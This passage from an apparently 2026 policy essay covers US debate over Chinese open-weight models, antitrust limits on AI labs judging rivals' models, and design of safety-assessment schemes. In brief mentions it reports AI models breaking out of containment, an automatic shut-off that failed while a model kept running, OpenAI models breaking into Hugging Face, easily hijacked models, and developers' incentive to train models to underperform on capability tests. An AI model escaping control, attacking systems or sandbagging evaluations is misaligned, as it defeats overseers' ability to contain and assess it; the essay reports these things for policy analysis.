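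OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Altman wrote that he was "glad to see this", and three days later IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) listed both OpenAI and Google as signatories. More than 270 organisations had signed when Microsoft stopped adding names, but Anthropic never did.

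### What the labs asked for in private

According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese open models. Axios quoted a single unnamed source close to the administration, who said that the leading labs or their allies asked for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the day before the letter appeared that he had not been involved in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese models. His denial doesn't rule out lobbying by his colleagues.

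OpenAI's signature on the letter is weak evidence of what the company wanted. The signatories opposed only "premature" restrictions, so OpenAI could have signed and also lobbied against Kimi K3 without contradicting itself if it thought restrictions on Chinese models were no longer premature.

Anthropic opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted measures to stop companies based in authoritarian states from distilling American models. It also called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* supports the tests but regards the distillation policy as an indirect way to remove Anthropic's main open-weight competitors.

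The White House reportedly preferred banning particular models to banning all Chinese ones, but months passed without either. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had added no Chinese developer to the Entity List for distillation. Pressure for a tougher line grew in November, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. The restriction makes it harder for Chinese developers to train their next models, but doesn't stop anyone from using the existing ones.

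Officials were also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters, and CNA published the report as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. The rule would discourage use without forbidding it, which is close to what Ball had predicted in July.

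### The House committees' report

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had obtained documents and briefings from three American companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support. Anysphere built the main model for Cursor, its programming tool, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

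The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already common in the American economy, though much of their use was hard to track. Companies chose them because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. The committees also concluded that much of China's progress came from copying American models, and that the Chinese state was backing open release to make other countries dependent. Finally, they found that the risks were growing and that ordinary tests might miss them.

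Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the committees' 12 recommendations. The government would ban Chinese models from its own systems and from work on federal contracts, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Nobody could buy them with federal cybersecurity grants. Companies and agencies would get an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. The committees also wanted tougher action against distillation and an independent board to investigate serious AI incidents. They did not recommend a general ban on private use.

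The committees also proposed a national programme to build American open-weight models with public computing power, shared testing facilities and guaranteed government customers. Participating developers would get lawful access to the leading American models for training. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, thought this would horrify the lobbyists of OpenAI and Anthropic, because it would help competitors learn from their models. The committees had consulted frontier AI developers, but they evidently didn't adopt the incumbents' interests on this point.

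None of the recommendations was law when the report appeared. The committees had not established that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information.

People in this dispute often conflate four claims about Chinese models: that they help with catastrophic misuse, that they may contain hidden flaws or state influence, that their makers copied American models, and that they undercut American companies. Each claim needs different evidence and could justify a different remedy. A useful test for each claim is whether the same finding about an American open-weight model would lead to the same restriction.

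### Help with catastrophic misuse

UK AISI and CAISI had found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks but was well behind the leading American models. The evidence grew stronger in September, when, according to the House committees, an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The committees did not name the developer in their foreword. This is a clear case of officials relying on a lab's judgement of a competitor's model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber work. That supports the concern but doesn't confirm that the model matches Mythos Preview.

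The committees also cite public reports that someone used a Chinese attack tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. These reports are evidence of real misuse, though the attacker might have succeeded with another model.

Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little to prevent such attacks. Using the models for customer service, as Airbnb does, doesn't threaten banks, and a criminal abroad could still download the weights. Requiring the companies that host models to check their customers might do more, because few people can run Kimi K3 themselves. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Amateurs would probably have to rent access, so the checks could stop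 some of them. Well-funded attackers could buy or rent the chips, and hosts in other countries might not check.

Restrictions would also take tools from defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company first tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, which refused because its safeguards couldn't distinguish Hugging Face's defensive work from an attack. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and examined more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. An American open-weight model without those safeguards might have worked as well, but a sudden ban would have left the company without its best available tool.

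The evidence of misuse justifies public warnings and help for defenders now. It could also justify targeted limits on hosting if tests showed that a model added a large risk. Those limits should apply equally to an American model with the same abilities, since its refusals could be removed too, and a rule that covered only Chinese weights would leave attackers free to use American ones. The government also intervened over American models' hacking abilities that summer, so it wasn't concerned only about Chinese models.

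### Hidden flaws and state influence

The second concern is mainly that a model might harm the people who use it. CAISI's tests showed that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack and repeated Chinese government narratives. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official for Just Security, cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If 20% of its programs normally had such flaws, up to 30% would have them after those requests. The finding doesn't show that anyone planned this, since training the model to avoid certain subjects could have affected its programming by accident, but customers would get faulty code in either case.

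War on the Rocks also points out that China's National Intelligence Law can require Chinese developers to assist with intelligence work. This is a serious worry for a company that sends its data to Moonshot's servers, but less so for one that runs downloaded weights on its own computers, because its data needn't go to China and Moonshot can't change the model afterwards. Any flaw already in the weights would remain.

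The House committees' claim that ordinary tests may miss such problems is plausible but hard to act on. Uren called this part of their report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system might have a flaw that nobody has found. He was reassured that DoorDash treats a model's answers and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the model's files for tampering. The same precautions would protect a company using an American model against both accidental and deliberate flaws.

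The former official offers a precedent for stronger measures. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help Russian intelligence services. The software's quality was not a factor. But antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives regular updates from its maker, while downloaded weights don't change unless the user changes them. The comparison is closer for a Chinese model that customers use through the developer's own service.

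This evidence supports keeping Chinese models out of government networks and the most sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, where even a small chance of sabotage matters and buyers can afford alternatives. It also supports warning other users. It seems too weak for a general ban, which would apply the same restriction to a restaurant's chatbot as to a power station. A rule against models that are easy to hijack should also cover American ones, but a rule based on a foreign government's power over the developer needn't, because a US agency has no reason to fear an American developer on those grounds.

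### Copying from American models

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned that Chinese companies had distilled American models on a large scale. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the models' outputs. In October, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude and changed its service to make copying harder. One new measure prevents users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

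This is reasonably good evidence that distillation happens, but it doesn't show that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have had much influence on Kimi K3. Ball also doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance, even though he works for a company that would benefit if people believed it did.

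Even if Moonshot had copied everything, the complaint would be about how it made the model, which doesn't determine whether the model is dangerous. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends that a company with such a complaint go to the International Trade Commission, an American agency that can keep products out of the country if they infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. Any resulting ban would be targeted and would come only after the accused company had a chance to answer the evidence. This process might not cover every case, since distillation can break a lab's terms of use without clearly infringing any of those rights.

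Congress has considered penalties for the developers. The Straits Times's *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* described a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would direct the government to identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copy American models and consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Entity List. But adding a company to the list does not by itself keep its models out of America. Zhipu was already on the list, and American programming tools had still adopted its models.

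An American company that copied Claude without permission might face a lawsuit, but officials would be unlikely to warn Airbnb that the resulting model was unsafe. Officials do not object to distillation itself. An April White House memorandum described legitimate distillation as important, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026), and the House committees want American open-weight developers to train on the leading models with permission.

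### Undercutting American companies

The claim that Chinese models take business from American labs has the strongest evidence. In August, open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones, handled 60% of the tokens from American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs work to different models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and its figures leave out companies that run the weights themselves. The committees also didn't work out what running a model privately costs.

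Low prices are not evidence of danger. If an American start-up offered the same model at the same price, most people would call that competition. The labs' loss of business could justify a safety restriction only if other evidence showed the model was unsafe.

The committees answer that Chinese prices are not ordinary competition, because leading developers are running at a heavy loss with help from state funds and subsidised computing. They compare this to Huawei, whose cheap equipment small American phone companies bought despite official warnings. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Terms for AI customers already show signs of tightening. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. China has also reportedly considered restricting exports of its best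 models.

Dependence on one country's suppliers can be a problem even if every model is safe. If new releases stopped, a company that had already downloaded the weights would have time to change suppliers, but it would lose future improvements, and replacing a model inside a complicated product can take months. The committees' proposal to build a good American alternative would address this and give customers more choice. A general ban would reduce dependence faster, but American companies would pay for it, with much of the money going to the labs that had warned about Chinese models.

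### Does it matter that a model is Chinese?

The former State Department official thinks it does, partly because Chinese developers publish much less about their safety tests than American developers do. The official still wants the government to set common standards for American and foreign models and to base restrictions on published results, which would make the restrictions harder to dismiss as protectionism. But the tests would include "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", which an American model is unlikely to fail, and American AI developers would help write the standards. A government may have good reasons to test for propaganda, but it could do so separately, so that biased answers about Taiwan didn't make a model appear more useful to a hacker.

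*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* takes the opposite view, arguing that treating Chinese open models as too risky and American ones as safe uses safety as "a smokescreen for protectionism". It proposes testing every capable model for its ability to assist with cyberattacks and biological weapons and to escape human control, and admitting those that pass to the American market. China could hardly object in principle, since it already reviews foreign and domestic models before developers offer them to the public. However, such tests may not find a deliberately hidden flaw. Moonshot could also publish its weights without submitting them for testing, and the rule would then restrict only American hosts and business customers.

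Kristy Loke, who studies China's approach to AI at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the leading labs had both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety". She found it suspicious that they were calling for slower development just as cheaper Chinese models were taking their customers. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also thought many of the safety fears were sincere, but he didn't want the companies to decide which risks were acceptable.

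The better argument for considering a model's origin is that a hostile government may control its developer. This argument is strongest when a customer gives the model secrets or lets it act in an important system. It is weak when the danger is that a criminal will download the weights, because the criminal doesn't care who made them.

A rule based on origin would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company, says it "substantially retrained" Qwen and runs it on its own infrastructure. Cursor, an American company, built its model on Kimi. If Larch had saved money by building on Qwen, it might lose its government customers and have to disclose on its website that it uses a Chinese model, even if its own version had passed every safety test. An incumbent that trains its models from scratch would have neither problem.

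## When joint judgements by competitors break antitrust law

OpenAI and Anthropic can each ask the American government to restrict a Chinese model, even for selfish reasons. But if they agreed to keep the model off the market themselves, they could face ruinous lawsuits. Any body in which labs judge outside models has to avoid such agreements.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone can usually choose whom it deals with. If one cloud company won't host Larch's model, Larch can try another, and a company that keeps refusing good products will lose business to its competitors. But in a group boycott, where all the large cloud companies agree to turn Larch away, Larch can't switch to another of them and none loses a customer to the others.

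Competitors also have good reasons to judge products together. A common standard ensures that a plug fits a socket, and a trusted safety mark saves buyers from testing the product themselves. Courts therefore assess most joint standards under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without this inquiry. They used to treat most boycotts the same way. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), about a buying cooperative that expelled a shop, the Supreme Court held that expulsion was automatically illegal only if the group had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete.

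A judge will consider whether competitors made the decision, what evidence they had, and whether they only published an opinion or also stopped others from dealing with the company they judged. A sincere concern for safety doesn't by itself make their conduct legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public.

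A successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times its losses. If a jury found that an illegal boycott had cost Larch $10 million, Larch could collect $30 million, and it could collect the whole sum from any one of the participants.

### The burner without a seal

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas suppliers and rival burner manufacturers, tested burners in its own laboratories and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant's burner failed twice. Radiant claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than some that had the seal, and that the tests had no objective standard and were influenced by its competitors. It also claimed that the gas suppliers in the association had agreed not to supply gas for burners without the seal, so customers who bought Radiant's burner could not have used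 it.

Two lower courts dismissed *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas*, partly because the loss of one small manufacturer didn't seem to hurt the public. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 1961 and let the case continue. The Court said that if the claims were true, the association's members had illegally shut a competitor out of the market, and it didn't matter that the competitor was too small for the public to miss.

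The Court was deciding only whether Radiant had described an illegal act, so the judgment doesn't establish that the tests were rigged. The most damaging act Radiant alleged was the agreement to withhold gas. Without that agreement, Radiant could still have tried to persuade customers that the association was wrong.

Large cloud companies are in a similar position to the gas suppliers, because few customers own enough chips to run a very large model. Google, one of the founders of SAFA, also rents out computing power. If SAFA failed Larch's model and published its reasons, Larch could answer them. If Google and other cloud companies then agreed to host only models that SAFA had passed, Larch's case would look much more like Radiant's. Each company could still decide separately to rely on SAFA's verdict, but a judge might infer an agreement if they had discussed it and then all refused Larch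 in the same week.

### The letter about a boiler

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had a safety code for boilers that 46 states had adopted. Volunteers from industry interpreted the code, which required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small company, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a time delay and won over an important customer in 1971.

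John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a question asking ASME whether a device with a time delay satisfied the code. ASME's staff passed the question to the chairman, who drafted the answer himself. The reply, on ASME's letterhead, warned that a boiler's water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

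Hydrolevel found out from a customer and complained. By then, James had become the subcommittee's chairman. ASME wrote again to explain that its code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for scrap value. A jury put its losses at $3.3 million before trebling, though an appeals court found the sum too high.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although ASME argued that it had gained nothing from the letter and had not known what its volunteers were doing. ASME had lent the volunteers its reputation, and customers believed the letter because it seemed to come from ASME. The majority also reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuses and that liability would encourage it to do so. The dissenters feared that the threat of triple damages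 would discourage non-profits from doing useful work.

A single informal answer damaged Hydrolevel, though nobody had banned or even tested its device. This suggests that a warning with no legal force can still ruin a small company if customers trust its source. An AI standards body will receive many requests for such answers. Suppose a hospital asks SAFA whether a model without account monitoring meets its standard, and an engineer on loan from Google drafts the reply. If he worded it to frighten the hospital away from Larch, SAFA could be liable even if its directors never saw the reply. An honest and accurate warning would be different, since the Court didn't forbid standards bodies to criticise products.

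### Steel companies at the annual meeting

The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980, the code approved steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, but not plastic conduit. A manufacturer of plastic conduit proposed adding it. Plastic was cheaper to install than steel and less likely to cause a short circuit, but there was some scientific reason to worry that it would give off toxic fumes if a tall building caught fire.

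One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then went to the annual meeting for a vote. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including employees who didn't work on electrical products and the wife of a sales director. At the meeting, organisers directed the recruits by walkie-talkie and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, the proposal would have won by 390 to 164, assuming all 230 voted as instructed.

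Allied Tube hadn't broken any of the association's rules, and it argued that the vote was a form of lobbying because so many governments would copy the result. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), seven of the nine justices rejected this argument. They let the plastic manufacturer keep damages of $3.8 million, trebled, for the sales it lost because builders and inspectors followed the association's code. This sum excluded losses caused by governments adopting the code. The Court accepted that Allied Tube could have presented honest scientific evidence to the association and argued forcefully for it, but held that it could not fill the meeting with voters who shared its financial interest in keeping plastic out.

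Open-weight models closely resemble the plastic conduit in *Allied Tube*, since both are cheap and carry real risks. Under that decision, a lab could give a standards body its evidence that Larch's published weights are dangerous. It would take a much greater legal risk if it helped choose voters who would reject open-weight models whatever the evidence.

Unlike the steel companies, three labs that controlled most of the seats on a body they had founded wouldn't need to recruit people to win a vote. Holding the seats wouldn't in itself make them liable, and the majority of independent directors that Hassabis wants would help. But the Court said that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents interested members from biasing the result. Without such a procedure, the body would find it harder to justify a decision against an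 outsider.

### Asking the government for a ban

Five weeks after *Radiant Burners*, the Supreme Court reached a seemingly opposite result in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961). Railway companies in the eastern United States had paid for a publicity campaign against long-distance trucks, some of it disguised as the work of independent citizens' groups. The campaign helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Court held that the railways had not broken antitrust law, even if they wanted to destroy their competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it applied the same rule to lobbying of executive officials.

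The Court reasoned that elected governments need to hear what people and businesses want, even when they have something to gain. It was also reluctant to read the Sherman Act in a way that would threaten the constitutional right to petition the government. Voters can hold officials responsible for a restriction the government imposes, but not companies that impose one by private agreement. Antitrust law would therefore let OpenAI and Anthropic jointly ask the Commerce Department to ban a rival's model, but they would risk breaking the law if they agreed to impose the same ban themselves.

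The protection has limits. In *California Motor Transport* (1972), large trucking companies had allegedly agreed to oppose their smaller rivals' licence applications with or without good reason. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because a company can't use official proceedings as a pretext for burdening a rival. Under later judgments, a lawsuit counts as a sham only if no reasonable person could expect it to succeed and the company brought it to hurt a competitor through the proceedings themselves. If an incumbent made a baseless complaint to regulators before every one of Larch's releases, hoping only for the delays, it might lose its protection. It would keep the protection if it had a reasonable case, even if it also hoped to profit. Judges are also less tolerant of false statements to a court or licensing agency than of exaggeration in a political campaign.

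Officials' approval doesn't make a private agreement lawful. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval could not protect them, since Congress had not authorised the scheme. Congress has not authorised SAFA either. The White House's request for common standards might make a federal prosecution less likely, but it wouldn't stop Larch from suing.

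Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made the same distinction in September 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reported that they objected to the companies acting together, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that they relied largely on public statements from 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's essay about slowing down.

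Those statements seem weak evidence of an agreement, because a chief executive can praise an idea without promising competitors anything. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could prove that the companies made private commitments to one another.

### The European Union's four conditions

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking it. The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which it revised in 2023, explain how a standards body can normally avoid trouble. They set out four conditions:

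- **Open participation.** Every competitor in the markets the standard affects can take part in setting it.
- **A transparent procedure.** Interested companies can find out in good time what the body is planning, discussing and deciding.
- **No duty to comply.** Companies remain free to sell products that don't follow the standard.
- **Fair access.** Anyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

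Larch would benefit most from the first condition, because it could object to a rule against open-weight models before the rule was final. SAFA would struggle to meet this condition if, as reported, it left Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round. The body could keep its test questions private and still have a transparent procedure if it explained what the questions measure, how it sets the pass mark and who voted for it.

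The third condition is the most awkward for a safety body, because it would leave a developer free to ignore a rule against publishing dangerous weights. A legislature can make a standard compulsory, but labs that tried to do so by agreement would risk breaking antitrust law. The fourth condition mainly concerns patents, because the owner of a patent on technology the standard requires could overcharge everyone who has to follow it. In AI, fair access might also require the safety body to offer Larch the same test software, documents and appointments as the body's founders, at a reasonable price.

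A scheme that fails one of the conditions isn't automatically illegal. The Commission would examine its actual effects, and the companies could argue that the benefits outweigh the harm and that consumers share in them. The Commission is much stricter about a standard that is part of a plan to exclude competitors. Its guidelines give the example of a trade association that sets a standard and then presses others not to sell products that don't meet it. The Commission also warns that giving one body the exclusive right to test products can restrict competition, though this may be justifiable for a while if the body has to recover high starting costs. This would matter most if SAFA ran the tests itself.

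### Sharing a warning, a test or a verdict

The legal risk of cooperating on safety varies widely, and is lowest when labs exchange technical information about threats. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If Anthropic told OpenAI how to recognise such accounts, both companies could protect themselves without learning about each other's prices or plans. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law if the sharing was properly designed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that statement as a model for AI, but notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

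Agreeing on a test is riskier but usually defensible. If three labs publish a common test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, buyers can compare models, and a small developer doesn't have to invent its own test. The agreement is harder to defend if the labs design the test around their own products, refuse to let others see how it works, or keep changing it just before a competitor's launch.

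The joint judgement with the greatest antitrust risk is an agreement to exclude a model that fails the labs' assessment. The labs might promise one another not to host the model, or press their customers not to buy it. The agreement's legality would depend on the labs' combined market power, the evidence against the model and whether a milder response would have worked. Even if the agreement were lawful, proving that could take years of litigation.

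A lab might tell its competitors that it has found a dangerous weakness in Larch's model, which would help them protect their customers. If the labs then agree in the same conversation that none of them will host the model, they have moved from sharing information to making a joint judgement. A careful lab could send the warning to Larch and the others, and let each decide separately what to do.

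### Does the law prevent useful cooperation?

In his September essay, Amodei suggested that the government mediate conversations between labs or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The best case for an exemption is Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), written by people at the Law Reform Institute who contributed to a bill that would create one. The paper argues that doubt about the law deters companies even from cooperation that a court would probably allow. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models may need to warn the other companies the same day, but company lawyers can take much longer to decide whether that is allowed.

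In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their main guidance on cooperation between competitors. They did not ask for views on a replacement until February 2026, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. A company can ask the agencies for advice on a particular plan, but an answer often takes months.

Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Lawfare analysis suggesting that the same concerns may also limit joint tests of unreleased models, which OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their 2025 exchange.

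This evidence doesn't show how much cooperation the law has prevented. Labs have obvious commercial reasons not to show a rival an unreleased model, and blaming antitrust law makes them look better than admitting those reasons. The Just Security article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also be to blame. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues more cautiously that the possibility of a lawsuit can discourage labs from cooperating even if their fears about the law are mistaken. He also suggests that labs could share computing power for safety tests, which would help smaller developers.

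OpenAI doesn't think it needs an antitrust exemption for what it is doing now. Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not have to wait for one to start work. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that Chris Lehane, also of OpenAI, later said the same about its discussions with the other two labs. This counts against the claim that labs can't cooperate at all under existing law. But those discussions appeared to concern safety work, so Lehane's statement doesn't mean that the labs could agree to delay their models without legal risk.

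Antitrust officials from both parties have been sceptical too. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any lab with a specific concern to discuss it. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

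Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the labs' request "a ruse". They want to structure safety talks without an exemption until Washington provides better leadership. Their charge of bad faith, like Gomez's accusation of a cartel, is hard to prove when a company's fears and interests coincide. The more practical objection is that an exemption would remove one of the few legal protections an outsider has when its competitors judge it together.

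New official guidance would be a milder remedy than an exemption because it wouldn't change anyone's rights. It could reassure companies about sharing threat information and using common tests, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and the subscribers' lawsuit shows that private plaintiffs are willing to sue. In cybersecurity, Congress followed the 2014 statement with a law protecting companies that share threat information.

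### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. Google supports it. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, Asianet Newsable relayed a Bloomberg report that the Banks and Schiff proposal had become part of that bill. The proposal would have no legal effect until Congress passed the defence bill and the president signed it.

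The Banks and Schiff bill lists the risks that would justify cooperation, including help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of control over AI, and the theft or dangerous use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information about these risks or assistance with them, including software and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI, as long as they first notified the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing.

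The bill has some useful safeguards. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their action had another purpose. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of that information. An incumbent that lent an engineer to test Larch's model would therefore risk losing the exemption if it used what the engineer learned to improve its own product.

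The bill's protection against boycotts is incomplete. Senator Schiff's office says boycotts would stay illegal, and the bill's exemption for sharing information explicitly doesn't permit boycotts, price-fixing or dividing up a market. But that limit doesn't apply to the exemption for agreements to delay or limit AI, where a boycott would be most likely. The bill also doesn't restrict those agreements to the participants' own models. If several cloud companies agreed not to host Larch's model because it might help hackers, they could argue that they had only agreed to limit the use of dangerous AI.

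The companies might lose, since a judge could find that they also wanted to protect their own products. But their purpose would be hard to determine if they sincerely feared the model and also expected to profit from its absence. The bill doesn't require them to show that their evidence was sound, that Larch had a chance to answer it, or that a less harmful measure would have failed. If they proved their purpose, the Justice Department could get a court to stop the agreement only by showing that it would probably increase the overall risk from AI, and not merely that it would harm competition.

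Larch might also not know about the agreement, because the bill would keep the companies' notice to the department secret from the public. Larch would see only that one cloud company after another had turned it down. The companies would have to notify the department before they acted, but they wouldn't have to wait for the department's approval.

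## Design features that separate safety rules from market protection

Larch may never learn whether companies refuse to host its model because they fear it or because they want its customers. But anyone can read the rules of an assessment scheme and ask how easily a competitor could use them to keep a safe model off the market. Ten features together make such misuse harder, though a scheme that has all of them can still make mistakes.

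### Which models the rule covers

A threshold should depend on what a model can do, so that it covers small but dangerous models, even though this costs more to administer than a threshold based on computing power. A capability threshold also gives developers a reason to train a model to do badly on the qualifying test, and whoever chooses the test can pick tasks that a particular rival's model is good at.

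In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. They admit that a specialised model could do badly on those tests and still be dangerous in its own field, so they suggest that a scheme could add separate thresholds for particular dangers. Expert regulators could also quickly exempt models that a threshold catches by mistake. That would help Larch, but a lab with good contacts in the regulator's office might get exemptions more easily, so the regulator should publish each exemption and the reasons for it.

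The incumbents' own models should face the same test, including models that only their employees use. Otherwise a scheme's founders could hold outsiders to a standard they don't meet themselves. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all confirmed that they failed to contain their models. On 20 September, an automatic shut-off also failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it. A test just before release may come too late to prevent such accidents.

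Inspecting internal models is expensive, and it exposes a lab's most valuable secrets to more people. A lab can also present its best-behaved model and not disclose riskier versions that it uses for research or has adapted for one customer. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistake "portfolio blindness". An assessor can reduce it by asking for a list of every model above the threshold and comparing the list with records of the lab's chip use.

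Outsiders can download Larch's model and repeat a test, but they can't do that with a closed model. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who all work for the AI company Martian, propose that large labs also publish a small model trained on the same data, with 0.5 to 5% as many parameters. They estimate that one with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. In one experiment they cite, a correction developed on a model with half a billion parameters almost eliminated a hidden, harmful behaviour in models up to six times the size, though frontier models are far larger. The small model could help outsiders study a closed model's behaviour, but it would lack the abilities that a danger test measures, so they couldn't use it to check whether the closed model deserved to pass.

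### Who decides

Nobody who works for a competing developer, or owns part of one, should set the pass mark for Larch's model or vote on the result. According to Fladgate, Musk suggested in September that rival labs test one another's models before release, which is close to the opposite.

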